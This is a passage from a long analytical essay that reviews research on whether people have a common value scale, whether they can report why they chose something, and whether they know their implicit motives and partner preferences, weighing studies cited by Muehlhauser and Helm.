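Someone comparing flats on location, size and rent might prefer whichever of two flats is better on more of them. They could then choose flat A over B for its location and size, B over C for its location and rent, and C over A for its rent and size. Their preferences would go in a circle, which couldn't happen if each flat had a fixed value on a single scale, because if A's value is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. Walasek and Brown say people's choices do sometimes go in circles like this. Such choices are only weak evidence against a common scale, though,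 since random variation in the value signals could also produce them.

Brain activity tracks value well, but that may not mean people calculate it. Walasek and Brown argue that simple rules often give the same results as a calculation. Suppose you rate one phone 9 for its battery and 6 for its camera, and another 3 for its battery and 7 for its camera. You would choose the first phone if you added the ratings, which total 15 and 10, but also if you compared only the batteries, where the phones differ most. A brain scan might then show activity that tracks the totals even though you never added the ratings.

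Defenders of a common currency can reply, as Walasek and Brown acknowledge, that the rule works for the phones because both ratings run from 0 to 10. Without such ratings, it is hard to say whether six hours of battery life is a larger difference than ten megapixels. A rule that picks the largest difference therefore needs some common scale, at least when the options are of very different kinds.

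The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses a more everyday example to argue that people can weigh different goods. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept treatment without hesitation if it raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she could be following a simple rule, such as treating dangerous infections first. But she would surely hesitate if the added risk were one in two, and she would accept more risk for a deadly infection than for a mild one. A rule that produced all these choices would be hard to distinguish from weighing one good against the other.

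The evidence supports a limited version of the common-currency hypothesis. People can often compare very different goods, and activity in at least one part of the brain tracks the results across several types of reward. The evidence doesn't show that people compare everything this way. Walasek and Brown are right that a signal for how well an option serves someone's present aim would look much like a signal for its value on a universal scale in a brain scanner.

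### What a common scale would not show

Different goods would remain different even if the brain valued them all on a perfect common scale. A supermarket prices bread and soap in the same currency. A shopper can work out from the prices how much of one to give up for the other, but not what either is for. Likewise, the brain might give the same score to a concert and a meal that a person wants for entirely different reasons.

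A hedonist might answer that the score is a prediction of pleasure, so people want the concert and the meal for the same reason after all. The scanning studies can't confirm this or rule it out, because they compare brain activity with what people choose or how much they will pay, not with how much pleasure they expect. In the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, people sometimes chose the option they expected to leave them less happy. In those cases, a signal that tracks choice would be stronger for the chosen option, while a signal that tracks expected happiness would be stronger for the other. Experiments with money, snacks and trinkets rarely distinguish between these signals, because people usually expect to enjoy what they pay for.

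A common scale also wouldn't make values short to describe, since a utility function can set an exact exchange rate between every pair of goods and still be complex. On the other hand, Muehlhauser and Helm's point that the brain may add up the values of a thing's properties is only weak evidence that values are many or complex. If someone chooses a snack for its taste and its health effects, the brain may well compute a value for each. But they might want health only as a means to something else, and adding two numbers is a simple rule.

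If Walasek and Brown are right that there is no common scale, the algorithmic form of the thesis has a different problem, because a person who can't rank research against teaching has no complete utility function to describe. The thesis would have to be about a description of the person's separate covering values and what makes each one relevant in a given situation. That description could easily be longer than a utility function, but it wouldn't have to be.

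### Attention and reference points

Finally, Muehlhauser and Helm argue that the brain's value signals change with circumstances. They cite Lim and colleagues on visual attention and De Martino and colleagues on ownership. Newer research makes the effect of attention look less certain, at least in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* (Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues, 2026), 20 students chose between two "lotteries" of snack foods while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera followed their eyes. Every few seconds they saw one snack from each lottery, and they chose when they had seen enough. The longer they looked at one lottery's snacks, the more likely they were to choose that lottery.

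Shevlin and colleagues use a simple model to explain how looking could have this effect. Suppose the left snack is worth 7 to you and the right one 3, and each snack's value counts only while you look at it. If you look left 70 per cent of the time, the left snack leads by 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4. If you look left only 30 per cent of the time, its lead is 0.3 × 7 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.

The real effect was much weaker. On average, the students gave a snack they weren't looking at 77 per cent of its normal weight. At that weight, the better snack is ahead by 4 if you look left 70 per cent of the time, and still ahead by about 3.1 if you look left 30 per cent of the time. Attention can easily decide a close choice, but would rarely make someone choose a snack they like much less.

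The brain results only partly matched the earlier work. The pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, consistently tracked the value that had built up over a decision, weighted by where the student had looked. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, signals for the snacks on the screen were weak and inconsistent, unlike in Lim and colleagues' study. An earlier version of the paper, *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals*, reported that looking amplified those signals, but the 2026 version no longer supports this. The effect may still exist, since the study had only twenty participants.

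People may also look longer at a snack because they have already chosen it. Zylberberg and colleagues tested this in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, using data from several earlier food experiments. If a snack counts for only 77 per cent of its value while a person looks away from it, looking away takes 2.3 points from a snack worth 10 but only about 0.5 from one worth 2. So the last snack a person looks at should predict their choice better when both snacks are attractive. The researchers found no such increase. They also expected the extra time people spent looking at their chosen snack to be greater when they had rated it lower than the other one, but found no difference.

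One proposal is that people choosing between snacks often make up their minds, look at the snack they have chosen, and only then press the button. This explains why people usually choose the last thing they looked at, but it doesn't fully explain the link between choice and total looking time. In other experiments, researchers controlled how long people saw each option, and people more often chose the one they had seen for longer. So attention probably affects choice, but less than researchers would infer from eye movements alone.

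A value signal can change with the reference point even when the thing being valued stays the same. If you own a mug, your brain may treat selling it as a loss from what you have, while a buyer's brain treats the same mug as a gain. Walasek and Brown mention a similar effect with pain, where the amount people will pay for relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. This wouldn't happen if each person had a fixed exchange rate between money and pain.

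Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic" as well as complex. The effects of attention and reference points are good evidence that values are dynamic. They also make a person's values harder to measure, because a scan or a choice reflects the situation as well as the person. But they add little to the length of a description of those values. The model of attention needs only one extra number for each person, and measuring gains and losses from a reference point takes a subtraction. Neither explains why someone rates one snack 7 and another 3, or how they would rate everything else they care about. If the thesis is true, explaining those ratings would require a long description.

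## Can people say why they chose what they chose?

Someone who prefers one snack to another can usually give a reason, such as taste. Psychologists disagree about whether people find such reasons by observing their own minds or by guessing. Muehlhauser and Helm held that people guess, and used people's mistakes about their own choices as evidence that they only partly know their values.

### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

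In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 shoppers which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

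Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions with a theory about what usually causes what. If you ask a man why he enjoyed a party, he may say he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checking that his worst enemies hadn't been present. His answer will be right if the theory fits his case, but he hasn't observed anything in his own mind.

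If this is correct, an outsider with the same theories should do just as well. Nisbett and Wilson describe a test of this by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, predicted how factors of this kind would affect their judgement of someone.

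The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing the ratings that different versions of the file received. They then calculated these correlations:

| Judgement | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic results count, but the observers were just as accurate. On the other three judgements, the readers were badly wrong in much the same way as the observers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

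That is a good standard, but the experiment applied it poorly. Each correlation compares group averages for only five factors, and each woman read only one version of the file. A reader whose applicant spilled the coffee never rated the same applicant without the spill, so she could have known exactly what she was thinking and still misjudged how much difference the coffee made. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons.

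A hidden influence can also exist alongside the reason a person gives. In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This doubled the chance, from 10 to 20 per cent on average, that they would later give a related answer, such as Tide when asked for a detergent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. But if 10 per cent of people give the answer without any prompting, about half of the students who gave it would have done so anyway, and the reasons they gave may have been true.

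Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this problem. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The two researchers say, too, that they deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their studies are good evidence that people can miss an influence on their choices, but can't show how often this happens in everyday life.

### Explaining a choice you didn't make

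Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that nobody was continuing its research programme. They had recently found a way to continue it, using a card trick to identify individuals who gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. The stockings study had shown that people as a group were wrong about their reasons, but it couldn't identify which individuals had been influenced by the stockings' position.

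In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and, in some rounds, explained the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter had hidden a photograph of the other woman behind each one. The switch took about two seconds and gave the participant the face they had just rejected, while the experimenter's sleeve covered the photograph they had chosen.

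The researchers tested 120 people. (Muehlhauser and Helm mention only men, but 70 of the participants were women.) They excluded two who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 per cent) at the time. Including swaps that people identified in an interview afterwards raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. Even participants who could look for as long as they liked at faces that were not much alike noticed only 27 per cent at the time.

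Independent raters found that people explained the swapped faces with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the faces they had really chosen. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the new face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. These reasons were clearly confabulations, meaning false explanations not intended as lies. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photo wasn't smiling. Many answers, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either.

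It goes too far to conclude that confabulation is the norm and that we need a special reason to believe anyone's explanation, a radical interpretation that Johansson and colleagues mention. Confabulated explanations can resemble true ones even if most explanations are true. The experimenters had also misled people about which face they had chosen, and someone who says that she likes the woman's dark hair may well like dark hair, even though she preferred the blonde for other reasons.

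Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They had 160 people rate moral statements in a paper survey that secretly reversed two of the statements when participants turned the page. Someone who had agreed that a practice should be forbidden now seemed to have said it should be permitted. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just given. This is more worrying than the result with faces, because most people presumably care more about their moral opinions than about which of two strangers is prettier.

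How often people notice the swaps varies widely between experiments. In computer versions that Johansson and colleagues ran before the card trick, people noticed 19 per cent of swaps between abstract patterns, 32 per cent between women's faces and 37 per cent between men's. Other researchers found much higher rates when people know the options or care about them. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of the swaps. Adults noticed almost every change to their answers about whether they had ever broken rules, such as by cheating in an exam.

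### Noticing without saying so

These rates depend mostly on what people report, and someone can notice a swap without mentioning it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the card trick had ruled out that people were just afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for better evidence by measuring participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

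In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen. After eight of their 30 choices, the computer swapped the photographs, so that for five seconds they saw the one they had not chosen. They then explained their choice. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, told them about the swaps, and had them pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

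| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that they picked out later | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs that they wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

In both experiments, pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for the others, even when people didn't report the swap. In the first experiment, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them. Ten people had reported none of the swaps while explaining their choices, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They weren't really confabulating, because they knew they hadn't chosen it. Those who reported only some swaps had often thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake.

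The later identifications are weaker evidence. Once people know about the trick, they can look at a pair, decide which picture they would have preferred, and infer that the experimenter showed them the other one. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences may have affected the results. The figure for faces is also much lower and includes some lucky guesses.

However, the memory test for faces missed many swaps that people had noticed, since participants later picked out only 53 per cent of the swaps they had reported aloud. If they remembered silently noticed swaps equally well, and otherwise picked pairs at the 9 per cent error rate, they must have noticed about 47 per cent of the unreported swaps to pick out 29 per cent of them (0.47 × 53 + 0.53 × 9 is roughly 29). This rough estimate suggests that about half of the apparent blindness to faces was real.

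In the experiment with faces, pupils also widened for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. Grassi and colleagues think this shows that people noticed the swaps. Another team found similar widening in 2023 and attributed it to mental effort without awareness of the swap. Pupils respond to both surprise and effort, so wider pupils don't show whether a person noticed the swap.

Grassi and colleagues explain the results by separating encoding, detection and reporting. A participant first has to encode the choice by forming a clear enough memory of it. They can then detect that the picture they receive doesn't match. Finally, they have to decide what caused the mismatch and whether to report it. They might blame their own memory, decide that the other picture is just as good, or not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Only a failure of encoding or detection counts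 as choice blindness. Even then, the person may have had no strong preference between two strangers, or may have forgotten which one they preferred, and neither would show that they had a preference they were unaware of.

Silent noticing may be more or less common in the original card trick. People who are handed a card can't blame a mismatch on pressing the wrong key, and three swaps give them less chance to become suspicious than eight. But they may be even more reluctant to complain when the experimenter is sitting opposite them. The card trick's 13 per cent is therefore best treated as a minimum.

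### Split-brain patients

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In these patients, a word flashed briefly on the left of a screen reaches only the right half of the brain, which in most people can't speak.

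When Gazzaniga flashed the instruction "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, the patient got up and started to leave. Asked where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke. In another test, a patient's right hemisphere saw a snowy scene and his left saw a chicken's claw. From a set of pictures, he chose a shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right. He explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, so he gave a reason that fitted the claw.

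These patients show that someone can invent a reason immediately, with no apparent sense of guessing. People with intact brains can probably do the same, because cutting a bundle of nerves seems unlikely to create a new ability to make up explanations. But the cases don't show how often people with intact brains do this, because the surgery cut off information the patients needed for a true answer, and in an intact brain that information can usually get through.

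The cases also show very little about values. The first patient may have been right that he liked Coke, even though he was wrong about why he stood up.

### Homes, films and informed observers

The experiments so far mostly put people in situations designed to fool them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) examines how well people understand more ordinary choices, in which they weigh several features. It reports five studies with 1,144 Americans in total.

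In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, kitchen and the traffic nearby. A third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each feature and what method they had used to decide.

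The researchers then worked out each person's weights and method from the choices alone. On the standard model, people score a home on each feature, multiply each score by how much they care about that feature, and add up the results. They can also simplify the task by considering only one feature, by giving equal weight to every feature they consider, or by noting only which home is better on each feature, not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which gives six possible methods in all.

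Suppose you give size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.2. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. On the standard model, A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.415 and B is worth 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.405, so you choose A. If you weighted both features equally, B would win 1.2 to 0.7. The researchers could tell little from one choice about which method you used, but the methods predict different patterns over 100 choices, and they could see which fitted best.

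People were surprisingly accurate about how much weight they gave each feature. The correlation between the weights they reported and the weights that best fitted their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

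Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified it completely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent by chance. Only 40 per cent of them used the standard model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, so they probably marked some correct self-reports as wrong.

In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each observer all the choices one original participant had made, and paid observers according to how accurately they identified that person's weights and method. The participants had received no such payment, yet they did better. For homes, their reported weights had an average correlation of 0.80 with the best-fitting weights, compared with about 0.63 for observers. For films, the figures were 0.57 and about 0.32. Participants also identified their method more accurately than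 observers did, but by a smaller margin.

This is a harder test than the one Nisbett and Bellows used, because their observers had only a general description to go on. The result is good evidence that people know something about their choices that they couldn't have learned just by watching themselves choose. Participants might have drawn on memories of earlier decisions, such as where to live, instead of introspection. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against this explanation.

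The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. But the 147 scientists' average prediction for the method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

The studies have important limitations. They presented homes in tables with nine rows, and people choosing a real home, without a list of its features, may find it harder to notice what influences them. The instruction to pay attention may also have helped participants. Their accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

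A 2026 student thesis on food choice found little awareness of this kind. It is weaker evidence than a journal article, because student theses don't usually go through the same peer review, but it is a reason not to assume that the results for homes apply to every kind of choice.

Nisbett and Wilson could also accept much of what Morris and colleagues found. They had predicted that people would be accurate about influences that are both noticeable and plausible, such as the size of a home. Morris and colleagues didn't ask about influences like the position of the stockings. They showed the two homes in random order, so a participant could have reported their weights perfectly without realising that they slightly favoured whichever home was on the right. But Nisbett and Wilson can't easily explain why the participants did so much better than well-informed observers.

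### Causes and values

Not knowing what caused a choice is different from not knowing what you value. A shopper may pick the stockings on the right without realizing that their position influenced her, but she still knows that she wants good stockings. She doesn't care which end of the table they come from, so she hasn't overlooked one of her values. If someone told her about the effect, she would probably want to correct for it.

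A person can also know the cause of a choice without knowing the value behind it. A doctor might know that she went into medicine because her father admired doctors, but still be unsure whether she wanted his approval or agreed with him that medicine was worthwhile.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. But they also described an experiment in which people misremembered their earlier opinions. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high school students what they thought about busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups that included a student secretly working for the researchers, who argued against the others' view. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it. When the researchers asked them to recall their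 original opinion, on average they remembered having opposed busing, even though they knew the researchers could check.

These students could say what they now thought, but didn't realise they had changed their minds. The moral survey may have had a similar effect on people who went on to defend the reversed statements. Both experiments suggest that some opinions are less stable than people believe. That makes a person's values harder to identify, but it doesn't show that the person has a fixed set of values they are unaware of.

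The weights Morris and colleagues measured are closer to values, since they represent how much a person cares about one thing compared with another. But people want a large kitchen mostly as a means to something else, such as cooking for friends. Nobody asked the participants what they wanted the kitchen for, so their accuracy doesn't show that they knew their final values.

The experiments with stockings and faces mainly show that people can be wrong about why they made a single choice, often one that hardly mattered to them, so Muehlhauser and Helm need other evidence for their claim that people partly don't know what they value. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn make the broader claim that much of a person's personality and attitudes is also inaccessible to consciousness. If they are right, people might be wrong about motives that shape their whole lives.

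## Do people know their own lasting motives?

The American psychologist David McClelland thought that people can't observe the motives that drive them, so there was little point in asking people about them. From the early 1950s, he and his colleagues had people make up stories about pictures instead. Psychologists still use this method to measure implicit motives, which are lasting motives that researchers infer from a person's stories rather than from what the person reports.

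Most of the research concerns the achievement, affiliation and power motives. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) defines each motive as a capacity for getting pleasure from something. For achievement it is mastering difficult tasks, for affiliation it is close, friendly relationships, and for power it is having an impact on other people.

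### Scoring a story

The scoring rules come from experiments. Researchers aroused a motive in one group, for instance by telling students that a test would reveal their intelligence, and compared this group's stories with those of people in a neutral state. They built the scoring system from the themes that were more common in the first group's stories.

Suppose a picture shows two women in a laboratory. You get a point for achievement if you write that one of them is desperate to find a cure first, a point for affiliation if you write that she is sad because her colleague is moving away, and a point for power if you write that she talks her boss into changing the project. A trained scorer adds up your points over several stories, usually adjusting for length because longer stories tend to earn more points.

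Köllner and Schultheiss collected studies in which people had both written stories and described their own motives or goals. They found 167 correlations from 56 samples, with 6,151 people in total. These were the averages:

| Motive | Average correlation | After correcting for unreliable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.095 | 0.130 |
| Achievement | 0.110 | 0.139 |
| Affiliation | 0.092 | 0.116 |
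| Power | 0.026 | 0.038 |

A correlation of 0.13 is very low. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of people whose stories score above average will also score above average on the questionnaire, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated. For power, the correlation wasn't clearly different from zero. People may be reluctant to admit they like power, but the results for the three motives were too close together to show that this lowered the correlation.

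Even a correlation of 0.13 may be too high. Older studies found much stronger correlations than newer ones, and by about 2000 the expected correlation was no longer clearly different from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers, who hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires, published mainly the studies in which the two methods gave similar results.

### Bad measurement or different motives?

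Two measures of the same thing can correlate poorly because one of them is unreliable. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. These averaged 0.857 for the stories and 0.747 for the questionnaires, so the correlation of 0.095 becomes 0.095 / √(0.857 × 0.747), or about 0.12. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected each result separately and got 0.13.

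However, the figure of 0.857 measures only how well two scorers agreed about the same stories, not whether the same person would write similar stories a month later. Köllner and Schultheiss admit that their correction has a weak basis. If the true reliability of the stories were only 0.3, the corrected correlation would be 0.20, which is still low. A correlation of 0.5 would require a reliability below 0.05, and scores that unreliable could hardly predict anything.

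Both measures predict what people do, but they predict different things. In a 1992 review of 105 articles on achievement, William Spangler found that picture stories predicted outcomes such as career success particularly well when the work itself was the incentive. Questionnaires predicted outcomes better when the incentives came from other people. In experiments by Joachim Brunstein and Günter Maier (2005), story scores predicted how much effort people put into a task, while questionnaire scores predicted whether they chose to continue with it. Unreliable measurement can't explain this pattern, because it would weaken all the predictions rather than make the two measures predict different things.

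The two measures also differ in form, since people write each story about a particular scene but answer the questionnaire about their behaviour in general. Todd Thrash and colleagues wrote questionnaire items to match the scoring categories for the stories and found somewhat better agreement, but later studies did not replicate this. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* compared three measures in 309 people in the United States and Germany. People's reports of their motives agreed with the personal goals they had committed to, but neither agreed much with their stories.

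McClelland's explanation was that people have two motivational systems, one that works through emotion and one that is part of their self-image. If he was right, Muehlhauser and Helm can say that people are largely unaware of one of the systems that drive them. But Köllner and Schultheiss describe the other system, which questionnaires measure, as representing "a person's values, beliefs, and goals". So on their account, the motives people fail to report are not their values.

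### Knowing what you would enjoy

An implicit motive is a capacity for pleasure, and people don't value everything they are capable of enjoying. A manager may get a thrill from giving orders but think the thrill is contemptible. If she says power doesn't matter to her, she may be describing her values correctly even though she is wrong about what excites her.

People who don't know their implicit motives could be less happy as a result. Brunstein, Schultheiss and Grässmann found in 1998 that people felt better when they made progress towards goals that suited their implicit motives, and that progress towards other goals helped much less. Someone with a strong affiliation motive, for example, may work for years to get a promotion and then feel no happier in the new job.

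Mistakes like this are common even without hidden motives. People's predictions of their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasts, often overstate how strongly and how long events will affect them. In a study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (1998), young academics expected that failing to get a permanent post would make them unhappy for years, but people who had been turned down several years earlier were about as happy as those who had succeeded. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some of the apparent error arises because people predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. Even if the errors are as large as Gilbert thought, they are errors about the effects of getting something. An academic who wants the post because it will make him happy has misjudged a means to happiness, while one who wants it for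 the sake of the research may not care that his forecast was wrong.

A wrong forecast can occasionally be a clue to someone's values. A woman who expects to be heartbroken when she leaves her church, and feels only relief, may reasonably conclude that her faith mattered less to her than she had thought. But she might instead have got over a real loss quickly, and she can't tell which from the wrong forecast alone.

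### Goals that words set off

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite a 2007 review by Melissa Ferguson, Ran Hassin and John Bargh to support their claim that many motives work unconsciously. Much of the research in this field uses priming, in which a seemingly unrelated word or picture affects how people perform a task.

In a typical experiment from 2001, Bargh and colleagues gave people a word puzzle that contained either neutral words or words about achievement, such as "strive" and "attain". The participants then worked on a demanding task they believed was unrelated. Those who had seen the achievement words did better, and Bargh's team concluded that the words had triggered a goal of performing well without the participants noticing.

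Over 1,100 publications had cited the paper by the time Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the work in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*. Their first experiment, with 98 people, found no effect, and those who had seen the achievement words did slightly worse. The second, with 66 people, added a five-minute delay because Bargh had reported that a delay strengthened the effect, but it also found no effect.

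Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies of how seeing words, called primes, affects behaviour and found an average effect of a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.33). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the words would outscore a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 59 per cent of the time. Wenhao Dai and colleagues (2023) found a similar average, 0.37, in 351 studies that also included primes unrelated to any particular behaviour, such as religious words.

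If the true effect is 0.33, the two failures are less surprising. An experiment that divides 98 people equally between two groups has only about a 37 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and one with 66 people has about a 27 per cent chance. The chance that both would fail is therefore nearly half (0.63 × 0.73 = 0.46). A reliable test would need almost 300 people. The same calculation also raises a problem for the original research, because small experiments on a small effect should have failed often, yet journals published mostly successes.

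The two meta-analyses looked for signs that researchers had left failed studies unpublished, and both found that their averages held up. Other psychologists distrust these checks, which depend on assumptions about the unpublished studies. They disagree most actively about workplace experiments. David Shanks and Miguel Vadillo argued in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) that the evidence came from small studies and a biased selection of results. Latham, Chen and colleagues replied in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023) that publication bias had made very little difference to the moderate effect they had found earlier. *Schoolbook Texts* lists several successful replications of Bargh's result, while *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation* says that attempts to replicate word priming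 have had a rather low success rate so far.

It is reasonable to believe that words sometimes have a small effect of this kind, but not to rely on any one experiment. Large studies whose researchers committed in advance to publishing the results would be more convincing than another average of old studies.

Priming gives little support to the claim that people don't know their values. Weingarten and colleagues found that words had a stronger effect when people valued the related goal, which suggests that the words remind people of goals they already have. A student who tries harder after reading "strive" probably knows that she values achievement but doesn't notice that the word affected her, just as the shoppers didn't notice that the position of the stockings affected their choice.

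### What people want in a partner

Researchers can test whether people are wrong about something that matters to them by comparing what they say they want with what attracts them. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks et al., 2024) made this comparison with 10,358 people in 43 countries.

Participants rated how desirable each of 35 traits would be in an ideal partner, from 1 to 11. The average rating was the stated preference for that trait. They also rated a real person on the same traits, either their current partner or, if single, the person they would most like to be with. They then answered six questions about their feelings for that person, such as how romantically interested they were.

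The revealed preference for a trait was the strength of the link between the trait ratings and these feelings across all participants. It was strongest for being a good lover, at 0.56. If one participant rated someone a standard deviation higher as a lover than another participant did, the first participant's feelings were on average 0.56 standard deviations more positive.

Eastwick and colleagues ranked the traits in both ways, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.85. Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, because the same six traits, including being disorganised and being quarrelsome, come last on both lists. Without those six, the correlation is 0.74. The largest differences were these:

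| Trait | Stated rank | Revealed rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Nice body | 26 | 16 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| Calm, emotionally stable | 12 | 20 |

People seem to care more about physical attraction than they say, and less about patience and calm. Heterosexual men and women both underestimated how much looks mattered to them, but women did so more. Women ranked "attractive", "nice body" and "sexy" an average of 13 places too low, and men about six. Women also slightly overestimated how much they cared about a partner's earning potential, and men slightly underestimated it. Men typically say they care more about looks than women do, and women say they care more about money, but this difference almost disappeared in the revealed preferences.

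These revealed preferences are an imperfect standard for judging what people say. Participants rated their own partners, and being in love may lead someone to see a partner as sexy and sweet-smelling, rather than the reverse. A link between sexual traits and romantic interest is also unsurprising. *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of Chinese students, adds that people may find it easier to describe responsibility or shared values than the effect of someone's voice or manner. They could therefore rank a trait low because they can't put its effect into words, even if they know it matters to them.

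The rankings compare averages, so they can't show whether individuals know how their own tastes differ from other people's. Eastwick and colleagues tested this by checking whether the link between a trait and romantic feelings is stronger in people who say they want that trait more. It is, but only slightly. The link averaged 0.27. It rose to about 0.31 for people whose stated desire for the trait was one standard deviation above average, and fell to about 0.23 for people one standard deviation below. The difference was largest for religion.

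This result may not show poor self-knowledge, because participants differed very little in what attracted them. Each participant rated four people they knew, so the researchers could estimate how much weight that participant gave each trait. Differences between participants in the weight they gave a typical trait explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in their romantic feelings. If nearly everyone wants a loyal and supportive partner, individuals have few distinctive tastes to know about.

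Across all 35 traits together, people did have more positive feelings for partners who matched their own particular ideals. The link was 0.19, or 0.11 after allowing for how well the partner matched the average person's ideal. People might have adjusted their ideals to suit the partner they had, so Eastwick and colleagues followed a separate group of Americans, 189 of whom stated their ideals while single and had a new partner about three and a half months later. The link between how well the new partner matched those earlier ideals and their feelings for that partner was 0.24. Among the 687 who stayed single, how well the person they most wanted matched their ideals didn't predict their feelings about that person.

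Other research is just as mixed. According to *A Critical Review of the Literature*, stated preferences predict people's interest in hypothetical partners but don't consistently predict their interest in people they meet face to face. *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, with 14,487 participants, found a clearer connection between stated preferences and real choices. People whom others would find more desirable set higher standards and ended up with partners who met more of their stated preferences.

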